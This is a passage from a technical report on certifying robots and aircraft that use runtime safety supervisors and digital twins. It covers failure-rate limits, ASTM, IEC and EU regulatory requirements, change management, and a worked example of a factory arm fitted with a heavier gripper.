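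The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had hit the ground in this way in more than eight years of service. The record is impressive, but the claim comes from people who develop such systems. An assessor would also want the official report on every fatal F-16 crash since 2014, to check whether the system was fitted and switched on, and how the investigators classified the accident.

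The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents, but the service record is too small to confirm this. Even if the 11 aircraft were saved in independent emergencies and the system never failed, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 24%.

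## Getting approval and keeping it after changes

An assessor needs more than test results. The assessor may work for a regulator, a certification body or the company that will operate the machine, and approves one version of the machine for one stated use. The table lists what the file for the hospital robot would contain.

| What the assessor asks for | Content for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
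| Hazard classification | How badly each failure could hurt someone, including a needless stop |
| Integrity level | How reliable the supervisor, scanner and brakes must be, and how strictly engineers developed them |
| Evidence of independence | Fault tests showing that one failed camera or processor cannot disable both the supervisor and the scanner |
| Credibility file for the twin | Validity domain, paired runs, safety margin, limits on recalibration |
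| Test results | False approvals and needless vetoes, reported separately, with a list of untested cases |
| Plan for changes | What the developer may change alone, what to retest and how to roll back |

### A roadmap for light aircraft

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes how a manufacturer could get automatic ground collision avoidance approved for small aeroplanes with a single piston engine. The FAA sponsored the research, but the document is not FAA policy, so a manufacturer who uses its reasoning still has to persuade the FAA.

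US aviation rules classify failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and normally require worse failures to be rarer. The roadmap gives each of the system's three design tenets its own failure class and limit.

| Tenet | Failure | Class | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | An erroneous takeover creates a risk of collision | Major, rising to hazardous at night, in cloud or near the ground | Once in 10,000 flight hours near airports, once in 100,000 en route |
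| Do not interfere | The system works as designed but takes over unnecessarily | Minor | Once in 1,000 hours en route, at least 1,000 feet above mountainous terrain; once in 10 hours in continuous low flight there |
| Prevent collisions | The system takes over but the aircraft still hits the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 |

The roadmap allows the catastrophic failure to occur more often than the hazardous one because, in the catastrophic case, the aircraft was already about to crash. The FAA already accepts similar failure rates for systems that prevent collisions between aircraft.

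The last limit needs a consistent unit, because the roadmap's list of failure classes gives it per flight hour while its supporting argument treats it as one in 1,000 takeovers. LeClair and colleagues quote an FAA estimate of about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility for these aircraft, so a system that never prevented a crash could still meet the hourly limit. The limit per takeover is much stricter. For the simulated Cessna described earlier, 1.55% of takeovers ended in a crash, about 15 times that limit.

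LeClair and colleagues also use a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision when the system is in use divided by the risk without it. The numerator includes collisions that the system cannot prevent, tries and fails to prevent, or causes. For the hospital robot, the equivalent is 0.000022/0.001, or 0.022. The ratio can be low even if the system itself causes harm, so the roadmap sets a separate limit for that harm. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a reason not to judge a safety system only by the accidents it prevents.

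Developers of self-supervising robots should be careful about borrowing these limits, which LeClair and colleagues restrict to systems that rescue an aircraft from an already catastrophic situation. The present accident rate is a fair baseline for ground collision avoidance because pilots may legally fly without it. Nobody would approve an unverified AI proposer to drive a robot through a hospital without its supervisor, so it is not enough for the combined system to be safer than the proposer alone.

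### Independence from the autopilot

The collision avoidance software in the roadmap sends commands to a certified autopilot instead of moving the aircraft's control surfaces directly. The autopilot limits how far and how fast the surfaces move, whatever command it receives, so the worst single failure of the software is a wrong manoeuvre at normal rates rather than a control surface driven to its mechanical stop. The pilot can disconnect the system if an alert comes in time.

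This separation allows the roadmap to class an erroneous takeover as major. If the software shared the autopilot's monitoring and limiting functions, the manufacturer would have to certify it as an autopilot. The roadmap assigns the software Design Assurance Level C, the middle of five levels. A robot developer can copy the arrangement by putting speed and force limits in a certified motor controller, where the supervisor cannot change them. The limits would not correct a bad forecast, however. If a mountain is missing from the digital twin, the autopilot will still smoothly execute a turn towards it.

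The conditions of an existing approval can also rule out the fallback. The manual for one autopilot fitted to the Piper Cherokee requires pilots to disengage it below 800 feet, or below 200 feet on approach. A ground collision avoidance system may need to use the autopilot below those heights, in which case the manufacturer would have to get the manual amended. Developers of other machines should check the conditions attached to the brakes, motors and controllers that their fallback uses.

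### Terrain data and the flight campaign

Nearly all the major or hazardous deficiencies that engineers first found in the military systems involved inaccurate, corrupted or missing terrain data. The roadmap therefore requires controlling the database from its creation to its use in flight, and a system that can handle gaps in the data without taking over needlessly. The version its team flew had separate databases for terrain, runways and obstacles. A twin's maps, object models and friction values need the same treatment, with a named supplier, an accuracy requirement and an integrity check each time the supervisor loads them.

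The team flew 53 sorties over 61.3 hours with a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle. The aircraft avoided the ground in re-creations of past accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues report few needless takeovers. Even with none, 61.3 hours would show only that the rate was below about one in 20 hours, with 95% confidence. To support the limit of one needless takeover in 1,000 hours, the aircraft would have to fly 3,000 hours without one. The limit of one erroneous takeover in 100,000 hours would require 300,000 hours without one. According to the roadmap, flight tests cannot measure such rates, and large numbers of randomised simulations are needed.

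The available simulations don't fill that gap completely. The roadmap requires the aircraft to clear terrain by 200 feet en route and 100 feet during take-off and landing, but Hook and colleagues simulated a version that had a target of 50 feet. That version also checked the terrain once a second, which LeClair and colleagues describe as historically too slow to avoid needless activations. A manufacturer would have to change both settings and then repeat the tests.

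### The supervisor's integrity level

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) is the standard closest to this report's subject. It covers runtime assurance, mainly for unmanned aircraft, and uses ground collision avoidance as an example, in which the pilot is treated as the unverified controller. ASTM still lists the standard as active. It is not a law, and an applicant has to agree with the aviation authority on how to use it.

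The standard requires engineers to develop the monitor, the switch and the fallback to the assurance level set in the hazard analysis. If the twin is part of the monitor, the twin's code must also meet that level, which is far easier for a small braking model than for a large physics engine.

ASTM also defines where a system may claim protection:

protected conditions = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some fallback covers).

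If the hospital robot's monitor works on slopes up to 5 degrees but its brakes are proven only up to 3 degrees, the protected range ends at 3 degrees. The developer must keep the system from operating outside that range. The standard also requires an analysis of the time from sensor input to the end of recovery, and it recommends stating an acceptable false alarm rate.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act more than once a year, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and each higher level allows a tenth as many. The hospital robot would make about nine unsafe proposals a year if it ran continuously, so this scale applies. If its stopping circuit fails unnoticed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and the robot tests the circuit every T hours, the average chance that the circuit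 has failed when needed is about 10⁻⁵ × T/2. To keep this below the 0.2% assumed in the risk sum, the robot must test the circuit at least once every 400 hours.

These figures describe random hardware failures. For design and software mistakes, IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Even with healthy hardware and correct code, a twin can approve an action that leads to a collision because the floor is more slippery than the model assumes. A SIL certificate for the supervisor's computer is therefore not evidence for the 1.5% false approval rate. The developer should claim a SIL for the scanner, brakes and decision code, and provide separate evidence for the twin's predictions.

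ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete application. It includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people. The standard would apply to a factory arm but not to the hospital robot, because it excludes service robots that work among the public.

### Rules for trusting a simulation

Standards for simulation credibility are a useful guide to what the twin's file should contain, but they are meant mainly for studies that people run and review before making a decision. NASA-STD-7009, which NASA introduced after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and revised in 2024, rates a simulation on factors such as the quality of its data, its comparison with reality and the uncertainty of its results. The ratings show a decision-maker where the evidence is weak. A self-supervising robot acts without such a person, so its developer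 must convert the weaknesses into margins and automatic vetoes.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices, bases the amount of evidence a model needs on the risk. The developer first writes down the question the model will be used to answer and exactly how people will use the answer. For the hospital robot, the question is whether the next 0.5 seconds of movement, followed by braking, will end without a collision. The developer then considers how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. An independent scanner makes the decision less dependent on the twin, so the twin needs less evidence.

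EU Regulation 2022/1426 and related UN guidance allow manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to use virtual tests as evidence for approval. The manufacturer must show that the simulation tools are capable, accurate, correct, usable and fit for purpose, and must compare their results with those of physical tests. A UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026, so manufacturers should check its status in each market. These rules concern the simulation tools used for testing. A digital twin inside the vehicle is part of the product being tested, and its documentation must be separate from that of the test tools.

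None of these documents fully covers a twin that starts from new sensor data every half-second, recalibrates itself and has to answer before a deadline. The proposer also searches for actions that pass the twin's check, a problem that an ordinary design study does not have. The developer has to add evidence on each of these points.

### European machinery law

In the European Union, the hospital robot would normally count as machinery. The Machinery Directive of 2006 still applies, but the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under the AI Act, a robot with AI in a safety function would have had to meet a second set of technical requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moves those requirements into machinery law.

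The European Commission must set out the details in a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The act will apply from 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's high-risk rules for products also take effect, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A UK Government explanatory memorandum lists data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, and risk and quality management among the act's subjects. Manufacturers may use relevant standards written for the AI Act until there are suitable ones under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP cautions that the practical effect will depend on the delegated act's contents.

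Some AI safety functions will need outside assessment from January 2027. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A supervisor that keeps learning during operation clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether the description covers a neural network that stops learning before sale, so its developer should ask an assessment body early. A supervisor that uses a fixed braking formula should fall outside the category, even if a learned proposer suggests the routes, as long as the proposer performs no safety function. The Regulation also requires "protection against corruption", which the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* describes as making machine security part of machine safety.

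Complying with a standard gives a legal presumption of conformity only if the European Commission has listed that standard. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* changed the list for the outgoing Directive on 4 September 2026. Manufacturers who want to rely on ISO 10218:2025 should check that list and the one replacing it under the new Regulation.

| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it leaves open for a live twin |
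|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 edition active | How to prove the twin's accuracy |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in wide use; a third has been in preparation | Wrong forecasts from healthy hardware and correct code |
| ISO 10218 | 2025 edition published | How to justify a forecast made during operation |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Which frozen neural networks count as "self-evolving" |
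| AI Act rules for machinery | Delegated act to apply from 2 August 2028 | The detailed technical requirements |
| NASA-STD-7009 and ASME V&V 40 | Editions of 2024 and 2018 | Deadlines, live inputs and automatic decisions |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | The vehicle's own onboard predictions |

### Which changes reopen the case

Approval applies to a combination of hardware, software, data and site. If any of them changes, some of the safety argument's seven premises need to be re-examined.

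| Change | Premises to re-examine | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Twin parameter, within its approved range | Prediction | Recorded emergency stops |
| Twin physics, map or software | Prediction, timing | Paired runs, independent bench, response time under full load |
| Sensor model or position | State estimate, timing | Missed-object trials, calibration, divergence thresholds |
| Proposer | Prediction for the new mix of actions, added danger | False approvals per decision, needless stops |
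| Site | State estimate, prediction, criterion, fallback | Local hazards, worst floor, movement of people |
| Brakes, motors, load or tool | Prediction, criterion, veto, fallback | Braking with the heaviest load, contact hazards, fault injection |

ASTM's standard is meant to let developers upgrade the unverified controller after certification with little further approval work. This is reasonable if the supervisor protects the system whatever the controller proposes, as in Black-Box Simplex with a sound bound on the twin's error, but not if the safety case relies on a false approval rate measured with the old controller.

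The change plan also matters legally. According to the industrial supplier item, a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee and that creates a new safety risk or increases an existing one. Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that the risk must be serious enough to require new guards, changes to the safety circuit or similar measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must repeat the CE marking process. A manufacturer can reduce the chance that a later change counts as a substantial modification by assessing likely changes in advance, including the range within which the twin may recalibrate itself.

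For each change, the developer can follow these steps:

1. Describe the change and list the premises it affects.
2. Give the complete set of twin, parameters, maps, criterion, proposer and sensor settings a new release number, and record the hardware it fits.
3. Test the release on an independent bench, including every past false approval.
4. Run it in shadow mode while the old release remains in control.
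5. Activate it on one machine with restricted speed and a written condition for rolling back.
6. Update the safety case, and get the assessor's agreement before activation if the change goes beyond the approved plan.

The TEA-DT project's safety-case template likewise requires a procedure for updating the case when monitoring reveals a problem.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Governed Capability Evolution*, 2026) tested a similar process on a simulated robot arm. Before activating a new software module, their system checked that other software could still call it, that the existing safety rules still constrained it, that its behaviour had not become worse, and that recovery still worked. They ran six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds. The checks reduced task success from 72.9% to 67.4%, but they prevented all unsafe activations, whose rate reached 60% by the last round without the checks.

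Shadow mode is worth the delay because it revealed 40% of the upgrade faults, and the isolated tests had missed all of these. No unsafe activations occurred in the 90 rounds, but even if all the rounds were independent, that result would be compatible with an unsafe activation rate of about 3%. Rollback failed in about a fifth of the cases in which behaviour drifted after activation, so a machine should reach a safe stop before it tries to restore an old release.

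### Example: a heavier gripper

Suppose a factory arm works beside people, and its owner replaces a 1 kg gripper with a 3 kg one that is 10 cm longer, which moves the fingertips from 1 metre to 1.1 metres from the base joint. The arm carries a 3 kg part and turns horizontally at 1.5 radians per second, and its brakes supply 40 newton metres of torque. The arm's own moment of inertia, its resistance to changes in rotation, is 6 kg m². If we treat the gripper and part as weights at the fingertips, we get the following results.

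| | Old gripper | New gripper | New gripper, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning speed | 1.5 rad/s | 1.5 rad/s | 1.2 rad/s |
| Total moment of inertia | 10 kg m² | 13.3 kg m² | 13.3 kg m² |
| Stopping distance at the fingertips | 0.28 m | 0.41 m | 0.26 m |
| Energy of movement | 11.3 J | 14.9 J | 9.5 J |

A twin that still contains the old gripper would underestimate the stopping distance by 13 cm and wrongly treat a 10 cm band around the workspace as out of reach. Slowing the arm to 1.2 radians per second brings the stopping distance and energy below their old values, but the twin still needs the new gripper's shape.

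With the new gripper, engineers must justify the prediction premise again, and also the safety criterion, because the gripper may pinch harder. For the fallback, they must check that the gripper holds the part when the power goes off. They must also check whether it blocks a wrist camera and whether its more complicated shape slows the simulation. The decision code has not changed, so its proof is still valid, but the stopping circuit needs a test with the new load.

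The team first updates the gripper's mass and shape in the twin, then measures braking at three speeds and three arm positions, with and without the part. Ten runs of each of the 18 combinations, at a minute per run, take three hours. If the safety case relies on a measured false approval rate, the team also measures that rate again on the bench. The arm then runs in shadow mode behind its existing scanner, whose protective zone must grow to cover the longer reach and stopping distance.

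If the manufacturer's instructions cover grippers of this mass and length, the owner can follow the approved plan. Otherwise, the larger scanner zone may count as a change to the safety circuit, and the owner should ask whether the new gripper is a substantial modification before using it.

Restoring the old software release while the new gripper is still attached would bring back the old gripper's mass and length, which are wrong for the new one. A technician who rolls back the software therefore has to refit the old gripper as well. The gripper should carry an identification chip, and the supervisor should keep the arm stopped unless the chip matches the release.
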